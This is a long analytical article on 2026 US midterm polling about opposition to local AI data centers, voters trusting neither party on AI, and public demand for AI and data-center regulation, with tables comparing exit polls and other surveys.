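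Most independents leaned toward one party. Independents who leaned Democratic were about 14 percent of all voters, those who leaned Republican were 11 percent, and those who leaned neither way were 8 percent. If the leaners had been as opposed as the party they leaned toward, and the rest had fallen halfway between the parties, 76 percent of independents would have been opposed, close to the actual 78 percent. Independents may therefore have been mostly a mixture of people who thought like Democrats and people who thought like Republicans.

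### Who the opponents were

CBS News said that most Republicans opposed a local data center and that most people who opposed one voted for Democrats. Both can be true, because the first claim is about a share of Republicans and the second is about a share of all opponents.

A party's share of the opponents depends on its size as well as on how many of its members were opposed:

share of opponents = share of voters × opposition rate / total opposition

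Republicans made up 27 percent of opponents. Republicans were 33 percent of voters, and 62 percent of them were opposed, so Republican opponents were 20.5 percent of all voters. Democratic opponents were 29.6 percent and independent opponents 25.7 percent. The three groups add up to 75.8 percent of voters, which matches the 76 percent that the networks reported, and 20.5 is 27 percent of 75.8.

| Party identification | Share of voters | Opposed | Share of opponents | Share of everyone else |
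|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | 34% | 87% | 39% | 18% |
| Independent | 33% | 78% | 34% | 30% |
| Republican | 33% | 62% | 27% | 52% |

Opposition would have divided similarly if the party shares of voters had been slightly different. With 37 percent Democrats, 28 percent independents and 35 percent Republicans, for example, Republicans would have been 29 percent of opponents.

The makeup of the opposition would vary much more from place to place. In a county where 60 percent of voters were Republicans and the rest were evenly split between Democrats and independents, the same opposition rates would put 70 percent of voters against a local data center, and just over half of those opponents would be Republicans. Democratic and independent opponents made up a majority of all voters nationally, but they could not in such a county.

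### How the opponents voted

Party identification can differ from the vote, so checking CBS News's second claim also requires estimating how opponents voted. In the ABC News results, 98 percent of Democrats, 56 percent of independents and 6 percent of Republicans voted for a Democratic House candidate. If the opponents in each group voted like the rest of their group, about 59 percent of all opponents voted Democratic and 39 percent voted Republican.

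The claim holds even if that assumption is wrong. If the opponents in each group had been as Republican as the figures allow, with every independent who did not vote for a Democrat opposing a local data center, 53 percent of opponents would still have voted Democratic.

By a similar calculation, at least 54 percent of people who voted for a Republican House candidate must have opposed a local data center, however the two answers overlapped. So the opposition among Republicans did not come only from people who identified with the party but voted for the other one.

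However, Democrats had about 54 percent of the House vote in these survey results, so if opinion on data centers had been unrelated to the vote, 54 percent of opponents would have voted Democratic. The estimate for opponents was 59 percent, only 5 points higher. The party makeup of the opponents cannot show whether their opposition changed anyone's vote, although CBS News wrote that it "benefited Democratic candidates".

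These estimates may be slightly low for Democrats. Democrats won about 56 percent of the House vote, 2 points more than the survey showed the morning after the election, and SSRS's later weighting should have removed most of that difference.

### How much of the gap is about party?

Democrats and Republicans differ in education and age, which are both related to opinion on data centers. These differences could produce a party gap even if party itself had no effect.

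Education probably accounts for a small part of the 25-point gap between the parties. The ABC News results imply that college graduates were just over half of voters for Democratic House candidates and just under 40 percent of voters for Republicans, a difference of about 15 points. Emerson's July poll found a 35-point difference between college graduates and people with a high school degree. Multiplying the two differences suggests that education could explain about 5 of the 25 points. That estimate is generous, because some of the difference Emerson found between education groups must be due to party.

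Age explains even less of the gap between the parties. Voters under 30 were about 15 percent of Democratic House voters and 6 percent of Republican ones, and the youngest adults in Annenberg's summer survey were 13 points more opposed than the oldest. Together, those differences account for only about 1 more point of the gap.

So most of the gap remains after roughly allowing for both. One likely reason is Trump, who promoted data centers throughout the campaign. In CNBC's October poll, quoted by Political Wire, 29 percent of people who identified with his "Make America Great Again" (MAGA) movement would support a data center near their home, compared with 24 percent of all Republicans and Republican-leaning voters. If MAGA supporters made up the same share of that group as in the exit poll, about 18 percent of the rest were in favor.

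Given this division within the party, the exit poll's finding of 62 percent opposition among Republicans is consistent with a nearly even split among MAGA Republicans. MAGA Republicans were 20 percent of midterm voters, and other Republicans were 13 percent. If the other Republicans had been as opposed as independents were, at 78 percent, only 52 percent of MAGA Republicans would have been opposed.

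### Why other polls found different gaps

Earlier polls also found more opposition among Democrats, but the gap ranged from 15 to 40 points.

| Survey (2026) | Groups compared | Democratic side opposed | Republican side opposed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg, June–July | Democrats and Republicans | 69% | 54% | 15 points |
| Politico/Public First, July | Harris voters and Trump voters | 53% | 33% | 20 points |
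| CNBC, October | Democrats and MAGA supporters | 80% | 40% | 40 points |
| Voter Poll, November | Democrats and Republicans | 87% | 62% | 25 points |

CNBC's gap is the largest partly because it compares all of one party with only the most loyal members of the other. Among all voters, 63 percent were opposed. If the sample had roughly the same party mix as the midterm electorate, opposition among all Republicans was probably in the mid-40s, and the gap between the parties would be about 35 points.

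The answer options explain much of the remaining difference between the two polls. In CNBC's poll, 31 percent of MAGA supporters took neither side, compared with 16 percent of Democrats. Republicans as a whole were also about twice as likely as Democrats to take neither side, if the estimate of Republican opposition in the mid-40s is right. Splitting these respondents evenly between support and opposition would put opposition at 88 percent of Democrats and about 60 percent of Republicans, each within 2 points of the exit poll. The two polls may therefore have measured much the same opinion, although most Republicans were opposed in the exit poll and fewer than half in CNBC's.

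Annenberg's survey does not fit this pattern. A quarter of adults chose its middle option, yet a majority of Republicans still opposed a data center in their area, and the gap between the parties was the smallest in the four surveys. Chance may partly explain this. The survey had 1,320 respondents and a margin of error of 3.5 points. If each party made up about a third of respondents, the margin would be about 6 points for one party and close to 9 for the gap between two parties, so the true gap could easily have been above 20 points.

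Only 53 percent of independents in Annenberg's survey were opposed, about the same as Republicans, whereas in the exit poll opposition was 16 points higher among independents than among Republicans. This difference is harder to explain, but the most plausible reason is that Annenberg's survey included adults who don't vote. Many independents in that group pay little attention to politics, and would be likely to choose a middle option on a subject they had barely heard of.

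Politico and Public First divided respondents by their 2024 vote, which puts independents on one side or the other. Trump's 2024 voters also include people who have since turned against him. If they had also become more critical of data centers, they would make the gap in this poll smaller than the gap between committed Democrats and Republicans.

The gap between the parties may also have widened during the year. In July the Washington Examiner reported that animosity toward data centers had grown faster among Democrats than among Republicans, while support fell among both. The autumn campaign could have continued that trend. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans included hard-line positions on data centers in their platforms. But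 Abbott in Texas and Ramaswamy in Ohio also turned against the industry before the vote, which gave Republicans in those states a reason to do the same. The four surveys differ too much to show whether the gap widened.

### A majority of Republicans once said yes

Not every poll found a Republican majority against local data centers. In a May poll by Napolitan News Service, 60 percent of Republicans favored a data center in their community. Among Democrats, 39 percent were in favor, 49 percent were opposed and 11 percent were unsure.

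Before asking its question, Napolitan News Service told the 1,000 registered voters it surveyed that a data center's computers power high-speed internet for uses such as remote work, telehealth and streaming. The description didn't mention AI, so Republicans who answered yes were agreeing to something rather different from the projects that candidates were fighting over by the autumn.

When CNBC asked in October about an AI data center within 10 miles of home, support was 24 percent among Republicans and those who leaned Republican, and 4 percent among Democrats. Both figures were about 35 points lower than in May, but the gap between the parties barely changed, from 21 points to 20. The similarity is partly luck, since different firms conducted the polls and the campaign came in between. Still, it suggests that wording and events can greatly change support in both parties without narrowing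 the gap. Republicans were less opposed than Democrats in every one of these polls, but whether most Republicans supported or opposed a local data center depended on the question.

### Is "bipartisan opposition" accurate?

Reports often said the parties agreed about data centers. In September, PBS ran a story about a poll on AI's environmental effects under the headline *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* (2026). Brookings had written in August that worries about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines.

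The exit poll and Annenberg's survey support calling the opposition bipartisan, if that means most people in each party are on the same side. CNBC's poll supports only a weaker claim about MAGA supporters, because the 40 percent who were opposed fell short of a majority, though they outnumbered those in favor by 11 points.

Most voters in both parties opposed a local data center, but the 25-point gap between them in the exit poll is too large to call the opposition unified. Thirty-eight percent of Republicans did not oppose one, compared with 13 percent of Democrats. Republicans were a third of voters but about half of everyone who wasn't opposed. A Republican official who approves a project will disappoint most of the party's voters, but a sizable minority will not object. A Democratic official who does the same will find far fewer such voters in the party.

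The shared opposition also benefited Democrats more than Republicans. Democrats had a 21-point advantage on AI data centers among battleground voters in a Hart Research poll, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge* (2026). Climate Power, the advocacy group that publicized the result, has an interest in showing that the issue helps Democrats, and the result covers only battleground voters. But it is plausible, because a Republican can oppose a data center and still see Trump's party as the industry's ally.

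Voters in both parties who agree on opposing local data centers may still disagree about AI itself. In CNBC's poll, nearly 55 percent of MAGA supporters wanted companies to keep developing advanced AI while Congress worked on regulations, and 27 percent preferred a pause. Only 29 percent would support a data center near their home, so at least a quarter of MAGA supporters wanted AI development to continue but would not support a data center nearby. They could side with Democrats against a particular project at a zoning hearing but disagree with them about a national moratorium.

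## What does it mean that 43 percent trusted neither party on AI?

In CNN's early results, 43 percent of voters trusted neither party to handle AI. At most 57 percent trusted one of them, so "neither" was the most common answer unless more than 43 percent chose the same party. Sampling error had little effect on the result, since the Voter Poll's overall margin of error was 0.6 points, as Mesa reported in *How Republicans got swept away by the blue tsunami in six charts* (2026).

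Independents alone can't account for the result. They were 33 percent of voters, so even if all of them answered "neither", the other 10 points must have come from Democrats and Republicans, or about 15 percent of the voters who identified with a party. Nearly all of them voted for one party or the other anyway. Since 76 percent of voters opposed a data center in their community, at least 19 percent both opposed one and trusted neither party on AI.

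The 43 percent figure does not show which party more voters trusted on AI. The remaining 57 percent could have split almost evenly, or 39 to 18, a 21-point lead.

### How often people say "neither" on other issues

Some people answer "neither" whatever the issue, so the 43 percent should be compared with a baseline. The best one comes from a July 2026 Pew survey that asked American adults which party they agreed with on 12 issues (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026, *Appendix*). On AI policy, 51 percent agreed with neither party, 23 percent with Republicans and 22 percent with Democrats. On education, 25 percent agreed with neither party, 41 percent with Democrats and 32 percent with Republicans.

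The share who trusted neither party was much higher on AI than on any other issue on the list. The budget deficit came next, at 33 percent, and immigration was lowest, at 21 percent. The average for the 11 issues other than AI was 26 percent. The share has changed little over time on the older issues. On abortion, it was between 24 and 29 percent in all seven surveys since 2016, across three presidencies. The highest figure for any issue other than AI since 2016 was 37 percent, for the deficit in September 2025.

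So about a quarter of adults will say "neither" on almost any issue, and about twice as many say it about AI. The usual share is probably lower among voters, because they tend to be more attached to a party. Cygnal (2026), a Republican polling firm that surveys voters, found 18 percent saying "neither" on government spending in June, and considered that high enough to point out to its clients. If the usual share among midterm voters was between 18 and 26 percent, the 43 percent for AI was 17 to 25 points higher, which is still a large difference but only about half of the full 43.

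The same difference between voters and adults may explain why CNN's 43 percent was lower than Pew's 51. The campaign also took place between the two polls. Pew also asked about agreement with a party's policies, while CNN's result concerned trust. Someone who agrees with neither party's AI policy, or has never heard of one, may still trust one party more than the other.

Surveyed voters wanted congressional candidates to talk about economic issues far more than any other topic, including AI, according to Pew Research Center's *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (2026).

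### Why other polls named a leader

The party ahead on AI varied from poll to poll. Fox News (2026) asked 1,001 registered voters in April which party would handle AI better, and Democrats led 51 percent to 46. In September, Republicans led 42 percent to 40 in a New York Times/Siena poll, as Rothschild reported in *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (2026). Two weeks later Democrats led 42 percent to 29 in Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026). The parties were nearly level in YouGov's *Party Handling of Issues*, with Democrats at 18 percent and Republicans at 20.

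| Survey | Respondents | Democrats | Republicans | Picked no party |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fox News, April 2026 | Registered voters | 51% | 46% | 3% |
| Pew Research Center, July 2026 | Adults | 22% | 23% | 55% |
| New York Times/Siena, September 2026 | Voters | 40% | 42% | 18% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | Registered voters | 42% | 29% | 29% |
| YouGov, *Party Handling of Issues* | Adult citizens | 18% | 20% | 63% |

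The figures in the last column range from 3 percent to 63 percent. Opinion cannot have varied that much, so most of the range must come from differences in the answers the polls offered. Pew offered "neither", and YouGov offered "both about the same" and "not sure". Quinnipiac's respondents had to volunteer that there was no difference between the parties, and Fox News evidently gave respondents little chance to avoid choosing a party.

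The economy is a good test of how much the answer options matter, because people have had decades to form a view of the parties on it. In Quinnipiac's poll, where respondents had to volunteer the answer, only 10 percent picked no party on the economy. In Pew's survey 25 percent said neither, and in an August Reuters/Ipsos poll 27 percent were not sure or preferred some other party, according to The Jerusalem Post (2026). Offering an answer other than the two parties therefore seems to add about 15 points even on a familiar subject.

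Voters who trust neither party can change which party appears to be ahead when they have to choose one. If the 43 percent in the exit poll had to choose and split 55 to 45 in favor of Democrats, Democrats would gain 23.65 points (55 percent of 43) and Republicans 19.35, shifting the margin 4.3 points toward Democrats. That would turn a 2-point Republican lead, like the one in the New York Times/Siena poll, into a Democratic lead of about 2 points.

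A 55–45 split is realistic, since independents in the Fox News poll favored Democrats by 54 percent to 46. If the 51 percent who said neither in Pew's survey split that way, Democrats would have 50 percent and Republicans 46, almost the same as the Fox News result. The same opinions could therefore have produced both Pew's tie, with half the public uncommitted, and the small Democratic lead in the Fox News poll, with almost everyone committed.

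The answer options are only part of the explanation. The New York Times/Siena and Quinnipiac polls, released two weeks apart, differed by 15 points on the margin between the parties. Democrats had about the same share in both, but the Republican share was 13 points lower in Quinnipiac's, where more people picked no party. Some Republican-leaning voters may name their party on AI only when pressed. In *Trump and AI* (2026), a mid-September survey of 1,007 likely voters, 42 percent of Republicans were not sure whether they approved of Trump's handling of AI policy, compared with 10 percent of Democrats.

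But even if all 11 extra points in Quinnipiac's last column had gone to Republicans, Democrats would still have led by 2. Chance could account for several more points, because the margin of error for a lead is roughly twice the margin for a single percentage. Trump's online attacks on AI "doomers" may also have mattered. He was making them in the week the New York Times/Siena poll came out, too late to affect its results but early enough to affect Quinnipiac's.

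The Republican lead looks like the exception. It was within the poll's margin of error, and Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that Democrats had a "significant advantage" on AI among likely voters surveyed in the following days. That result is harder to dismiss because Rasmussen's polls usually favor Republicans.

The New York Times/Siena poll is still useful for comparing groups. AI was the only issue on which Republicans led. Democrats led by 7 points on the economy and 10 on the deficit, so some people who preferred Democrats on those issues must have chosen differently on AI. Republicans led on AI by 14 points among men and 15 among people aged 45 to 64, but trailed by 6 among women and 32 among people under 30. Seven weeks later, men voted for Democratic House candidates by 50 percent to 48, according to Mesa, so men's opinion on AI in September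 was a poor guide to how they would vote.

Quinnipiac's poll suggests the opposite. The Democrats' 13-point lead on AI was close to their 12-point lead in the race for the House, so many respondents may have named the party they already preferred. Neither pattern suggests that voters had compared the parties' plans for AI.

### AI and data centers are different questions

The largest lead in any of these polls was the Democrats' 21 points on AI data centers among battleground voters in the Hart Research survey. In August, Climate Power had found neither party ahead on the issue, according to NJTODAY.NEWS. Respondents to the Hart survey also thought, by 56 percent to 20, that the president and his party put data centers ahead of the public.

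The group had a stake in the result. In August it had sent a memo to the Democratic Party's national committee and its committees for House, Senate and governors' races, urging Democrats to campaign on data centers, according to Axios' *Climate group presses Dems to seize on data center backlash* (2026). A 21-point swing by Election Day would show that the advice was good, so the size of the swing calls for some caution. Its direction is easy to believe, since Democrats paid for most of the campaign advertising on the subject.

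The Hart result is compatible with CNN's. A voter can think Democrats will do more to keep a data center's costs off household electricity bills and still trust neither party to deal with job losses or dangerous AI systems. Data centers gave candidates something specific to promise, such as a moratorium or an end to a tax break. AI covers much more, and a 21-point advantage on one part of it does not imply a lead on the rest.

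### What a neither-party answer can mean

A voter might say "neither" because they find both parties' records on AI inadequate. Others may have no opinion yet, see no difference between the parties, or dislike both on every subject. The 43 percent surely includes all of these people, and the polls give a rough idea of the proportions.

Dislike of both parties was widespread in 2026. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 26 percent of voters approved of the Republicans in Congress and 22 percent approved of the Democrats. In a New York Times/Siena survey the same year, large majorities were unsatisfied with both parties. The share of voters who trusted neither party on the issues had already more than doubled between May and September 2025, according to Cygnal (2025).

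But people who dislike both parties often still prefer one of them. The Missouri television station KQ2 reported that before the midterms, voters with unfavorable views of both parties favored Democrats by 31 points, mostly out of opposition to Republicans. *Inside the coalition that powered Democrats' midterm victory* (Edwards-Levy, CNN, 2026) described the winning coalition as united against Trump but split over which issues mattered most. General dislike of the parties probably explains the roughly one quarter who say "neither" on any issue. It cannot explain why twice as many said so about AI, since the parties were equally unpopular when Pew asked the same people about education.

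Much of the difference seems to come from people who had not formed an opinion. Quinnipiac and YouGov both separated those who saw no difference between the parties from those who were unsure or gave no opinion, and both asked about the economy as well as AI:

| | No difference: economy | No difference: AI | No opinion or not sure: economy | No opinion or not sure: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 6% | 13% | 4% | 16% |
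| YouGov, *Party Handling of Issues* | 19% | 30% | 14% | 33% |

In Quinnipiac's poll, the share who picked no party was 19 points higher on AI than on the economy, and people with no opinion made up 12 of those points. In YouGov's poll, the share was 30 points higher, and people who were not sure made up 19 of those points. These groups made up 63 percent of the increase in both polls, even though the overall levels were far apart. If the exit poll followed the same pattern, 11 to 16 of its 43 points came from voters who had not made up their minds. This is only an estimate, because some people with no opinion would leave the question blank instead of answering "neither".

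Many people were also unsure about other AI policy questions. In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026), from the spring survey, 33 percent of adults were not sure whether the federal government or the states should lead on regulating AI. In the *Trump and AI* survey, 29 percent of likely voters were not sure about Trump's handling of AI policy, while only 2 percent were unsure about his performance as president. Nearly a third could not say whether he put innovation or safety first in AI, even though he has very publicly supported the industry.

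Voters who saw no difference between the parties had some grounds for that view. Rothschild wrote in September that both parties' positions on AI kept shifting and that Democrats had no unified plan. By November, candidates in both parties had turned against data centers, and Reason argued that this made it harder for Democrats to set themselves apart. That argument is stronger in some states than nationally, because Trump kept praising data centers and many voters judge the Republican Party by its president.

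Outright distrust is the hardest to measure, because people who distrust both parties may give answers that can also mean something else. Those who say "no difference" may think both parties are acceptable or that both are hopeless. Corruption is a useful comparison, since few people think either party's record on it is acceptable. In Quinnipiac's poll, 16 percent volunteered that there was no difference between the parties on corruption, and only 6 percent had no opinion. On AI, more people had no opinion than saw no difference.

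Other polls nevertheless provide some evidence of distrust. According to The Washington Times (2026), an NBC News poll of 1,000 registered voters in early March found that voters trusted neither party to handle AI. UMass Poll's *Just 1 in 9 Americans Support AI Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that in September, 57 percent of Americans said Trump had handled AI poorly, up 7 points since March, and 23 percent said he had handled it well. Yet only 42 percent of voters in Quinnipiac's poll that month thought Democrats would do a better job. The two polls surveyed different groups, but the 15-point gap suggests that many people disapproved of Trump's handling of AI without trusting Democrats to do better.

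Voters who trusted neither party on AI may have had concerns broader than either party's AI policy. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (2026), Mills describes a discussion in which Andrew Mamo, who advised campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said voters "weren't really mad about any one very specific thing happening with AI" but were upset that the world seemed to be slipping out of their control. Distrust of technology companies and the federal government could also have led them to trust neither party. A better AI bill wouldn't easily win over voters with these broader concerns.

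A pollster could separate these explanations with a fairly simple experiment. Half the respondents, chosen at random, would choose between the two parties and "neither". The other half would choose between the two parties, "both equally", "not sure" and "I distrust both on this". Comparing their answers would show how many people use "neither" to mean something milder than distrust. Asking the same respondents about health care and the economy would identify those who say "neither" on every issue. Asking them to describe each party's position on AI would show who knew enough to judge.

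Interviewing the same people again in a year would also help distinguish between the explanations. Voters without an opinion should start choosing a party as they learn more, particularly with Democrats running Congress and taking recorded votes on AI, while voters who distrust both parties have no such reason to change their answer. If people chose "neither" because the parties look alike, that answer should be more common in states like Ohio, where both candidates for governor proposed a moratorium on data centers, than in states where the candidates openly disagreed.

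## Did Americans want more regulation of AI and data centers?

Most Americans, including most people in each party, wanted more regulation of AI and data centers. In a survey that the University of Southern California (USC) published the day before the election, 76 percent said the government was doing too little to regulate AI, and 78 percent said the same about data centers. Few Americans thought the government should leave AI alone, although 43 percent of voters in the exit poll trusted neither party to handle it.

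Allison Agsten and Wändi Bruine de Bruin, both of USC, reported the survey results in *Ahead of the Midterms, Most Americans Want More Regulation of AI* (2026). USC Annenberg's Center for Climate Journalism and Communication released the survey alongside a new podcast season on AI, data centers and trust. The USC center is not involved in the surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg center, which also asked about regulation.

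### How USC found its respondents

The 2,980 people who took the survey in October belong to the Understanding America Study, a standing panel of about 15,000 people. According to the study's account of recruitment, USC mails letters to a random sample of postal addresses, followed by invitations to sign up online, and does not accept volunteers. Households that don't respond get a paper questionnaire on which people can say whether they want to join. Any adult in the household may take part. Members earn $20 for every 30 minutes of survey time, and USC provides a device and internet access to those who need them.

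This method avoids the main worry about panels that recruit through online advertising, as Verasight's partly does for the exit poll. It also reaches people who are rarely online, who might have different opinions about AI. It can't remove every bias, because many people ignore the letters. The Understanding America Study's *UAS Brochure* (2024) gives a participation rate of 70 to 80 percent, but that rate covers only people who have already joined.

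The margin of error for the 76 percent would be about 2 points if weighting reduced the survey's precision as much as it did in Pennsylvania's spring survey, which had a design effect of 1.68.

### Who wanted more regulation

| Group in the USC survey | Too little on AI | Too little on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| All adults | 76% | 78% |
| Democrats | 86% | 88% |
| Independents and others | 72% | 73% |
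| Republicans | 68% | 69% |
| Gen Z and Millennials | 74% | 75% |
| Older generations, as published | 79% | 77% |

The survey covered adults, not voters. Adjusting the shares of Democrats, independents and Republicans to match those among midterm voters barely changes the totals, which become 75 percent on AI and 77 percent on data centers.

People who used AI every day were only slightly less likely than others to want more regulation. Seventy-three percent of them said the government was doing too little on AI and data centers, compared with 77 percent of weekly users, 78 percent of monthly users, 84 percent of people who used AI less often and 76 percent of those who never used it. The 3-point gap between daily users and nonusers is surprisingly small, because heavy users are much less likely than nonusers to expect AI to harm the country. Many people who find AI useful evidently still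 want the government to do more about it.

Regional differences were modest too. In the West, 80 percent of people said the government was doing too little on AI, compared with 77 percent in the Northeast, 75 percent in the Midwest and 73 percent in the South. The figures for data centers were similar.

The last row of the table probably contains a misprint. The total for all adults has to fall between the figures for younger and older people, but on data centers the total is 78 percent and the published figures for the two groups are 75 and 77 percent. Rounding can't explain the difference. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin most likely reversed the two figures for older generations, which should be 77 percent on AI and 79 percent on data centers. Both totals would then fall between the figures for the two groups, and older people, like every other group in the table, would be slightly more likely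 to say "too little" about data centers than about AI. The error is only 2 points and does not affect the main finding.

### What other polls found

The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center had asked about AI regulation twice earlier in the year. In the spring, 65 percent of adults said the government had done too little, 26 percent said about the right amount and 8 percent said too much, according to the center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact*. By the summer, 68 percent said "too little", a change within the margin of error. The rise in opposition to local data centers over the same months therefore did not depend on growing support for AI regulation.

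Sixty percent of respondents said there should be more regulation to limit AI's potential negative impact on society, according to Navigator Research's *Views of AI and data centers*.

| Survey | All | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg (Pennsylvania), February–March 2026 | 65% | 77% | 72% | 53% |
| Annenberg (Pennsylvania), June–July 2026 | 68% | 80% | 61% | 58% |
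| USC, October 2026 | 76% | 86% | 72% | 68% |
| Navigator Research | 60% | 63% | 52% | 59% |

The 11-point drop among independents between Pennsylvania's two surveys is uncertain because the spring survey included only 115 of them, giving a margin of error of more than 10 points. The group was small because that survey counted people who leaned toward a party as members of that party.

USC's 76 percent is 8 points above Pennsylvania's summer result, which is more than chance would easily produce. Party makeup can't explain the gap, since USC's figure was higher in every group. Opinion may have shifted between the two surveys. By October, the risk of powerful AI models escaping human control had become a more pressing public concern, and even leaders of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), an Associated Press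 story. But the universities used different panels, so only a repeat of the same survey could confirm a rise.

The AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and NORC, polled 2,140 adults on September 24–28. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported that 64 percent held that view, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. Only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. The share of Republicans who thought AI was developing too fast was 14 points lower than the share who wanted more regulation in USC's survey. The polls are separate, but the gap is consistent with some Republicans wanting rules for AI without wanting to slow it down.

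About 8 in 10 adults in the AP-NORC poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and nearly as many said the same about protecting workers. Democrats and Republicans largely agreed on both. Thirty-nine percent of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, close to the exit poll's figure.

After the election, the Republican polling firm Cygnal asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on. Cygnal's chief executive, Brent Buchanan, said in a discussion that Mills described that respondents put AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This suggests that the AI industry is unpopular, since insurers and drug companies have been political targets for decades. But the result is weaker evidence of demand for regulation than the other polls, because the question presupposed that Democrats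 should crack down on some industry, and a voter could pick AI companies from a list without having thought about them.

### Which rules, and at what cost?

The 76 percent figure measures dissatisfaction with the current level of regulation, and it includes people who would disagree strongly about a particular bill. A person who wants AI companies to report serious accidents and a person who wants to ban advanced AI would both say the government is doing too little. Someone who doesn't know the current rules might say the same.

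Polls are more specific about data centers than about AI. In July, the AP-NORC Center and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked 3,424 adults about data center policies. *Americans are increasingly concerned about the environmental consequences of AI* (Labow, 2026) reports that most people, regardless of party, supported making data centers pay for upgrades to the electric grid, requiring them to use clean energy, and limiting how many data centers companies could build. The first two policies would let construction continue on certain conditions, while the third would stop some of it. People can consistently support all three, but their support doesn't show which one they would give up in a negotiation.

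Chalfant (2026) reports in *Americans open to data centers with guardrails, poll finds* that support for statewide moratoriums, the strictest option, softened when companies committed to paying the related electricity costs and reducing the local environmental impact. But people answering a poll may assume that companies will keep their promises. Residents facing a real project have to decide whether to believe them, and the USC survey suggests that most would not. A legal requirement to pay might therefore reassure residents more than a voluntary pledge.

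People who share the goals of "human control" and "protecting workers" can support very different AI laws. Speakers in the discussion with Buchanan raised several. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, wanted product-liability rules and a federal agency that would evaluate AI systems before companies released them. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, thought existing liability law could handle some specific harms but not a threat to human existence, and pointed to testing before release and incident reporting as further safeguards. On job losses, the Democratic adviser Andrew Mamo conceded that policymakers did not yet have robust answers. He mentioned rules on AI-related layoffs but said it would be hard to prove that automation had caused a particular layoff.

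None of the regulation questions mentioned a downside. Testing could delay useful products, and limits on data centers could mean fewer construction jobs and less tax revenue for a town. In the AP-NORC poll from September, about half of adults called promoting innovation highly important, and most said the same about economic growth. Since about 80 percent wanted human control to be a high priority, at least about 30 percent must have wanted both that and innovation. How they would choose between the two is unknown.

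Republicans and Democrats would probably agree less if the question mentioned a drawback of regulation. Republicans care more than Democrats about growth and competition with China, while Democrats care more about preventing environmental harm. A Republican who wants more regulation of data centers might still reject a clean-energy rule that delayed their construction, and a Democrat might consider the delay worthwhile.

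### Who should write the rules?

"The government" could mean Congress, a governor or a county commission. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which reports the spring survey's results, shows that 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead on AI and 15 percent wanted the states to. Democrats preferred the federal government by 57 percent to 15, and Republicans by 48 to 15. The question did not cover data centers, where local control of zoning might lead people to answer differently.

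People can prefer federal leadership and still want states to be free to act. The advocacy group Demand Progress found that 56 percent of Democratic voters and 62 percent of independents wanted Hakeem Jeffries and Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leaders in Congress, to work hard to block a Republican policy of preventing states from regulating AI. Calling the policy Republican must have increased opposition among Democrats, but that explains less of the result among independents.

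Agreement between the parties also weakens when a poll names a politician. In the spring survey, Democrats were 24 points more likely than Republicans to say the government had done too little on AI. In the same survey, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said Kamala Harris, who lost to Trump in 2024, would have regulated AI better than he had, a gap of 65 points. The Annenberg Public Policy Center noted that this was the smallest gap on any of the eight issues it tested, though the gap on prescription drug prices was only a point larger. AI also had the highest share of respondents, 24 percent, who thought Harris would have done about the same as Trump.

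### Wanting rules from a government people distrust

In the USC survey, 59 percent of Americans did not trust the national government "at all" to do what was best for society in developing data centers, yet 78 percent wanted more government regulation of them. Because these figures add up to 137 percent, at least 37 percent of Americans, or nearly half of those who wanted more regulation, must have held both views.

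These opinions can be consistent. Americans trusted big technology companies even less than the government, with 71 percent not trusting them at all on data centers. A person who distrusts both may still prefer that officials, whom voters can remove, set limits on companies. Agsten and Bruine de Bruin call distrust of the companies a "key predictor" of wanting regulation, which fits this explanation but does not prove that distrust causes the demand for rules.

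People can also say that the government regulates too little because they distrust it. Fortune quoted Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, who complained that the president was letting AI companies "do whatever they want". Many people shared her suspicion. The Tech Oversight Project's *National Tracking Poll #2512120* (2026) reports that, of 1,800 people polled in December 2025, 49 percent thought Big Tech benefited most when the president made AI policy, and 7 percent thought ordinary consumers and families did. In Demand Progress's poll, 81 percent of Democratic and independent voters and 74 percent of Republicans believed that large technology companies had too much influence over AI policy. Both groups campaign against the power of these companies and chose the questions, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

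Dislike of Trump explains part of the distrust, since 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproved of how he was handling AI. But it can't explain all of it, because Republicans in the USC survey were only slightly less negative about the national government than other Americans, even though their party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress.

Some people who expect AI to do harm may oppose more regulation because they distrust the government. They could expect it to make the harm worse, for example by writing rules that protect the largest companies from competitors. In Pennsylvania's spring survey, 12 percent of those who expected AI's impact to be very negative said the government had already done too much to regulate it, compared with 4 percent of those who expected a very positive impact. However, the groups were small, and some respondents may have misread the question.

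People who want regulation but distrust regulators may care what type of rule is adopted. A cap on the number of data centers, or a law making them pay for grid upgrades, leaves officials relatively little discretion, and anyone can check whether a company has complied. Penniman's proposed agency would need the public to trust its judgment about systems that few people can evaluate themselves. Majorities in both parties already support the simpler data center rules, but it is less clear that they would accept an agency with broad powers over AI.

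## Why did voters object to data centers near them?

The exit poll measured how many voters opposed a data center in their community, but the networks did not report any question about why. Other pollsters asked, and electricity costs were usually the top reason.

### What people worried about

In late October, the pollster TrueDot asked 1,952 registered voters what concerned them about data centers. Their top concern was higher electricity bills, according to Lundry. Navigator Research had asked a similar question in September, and *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reported the same top concern.

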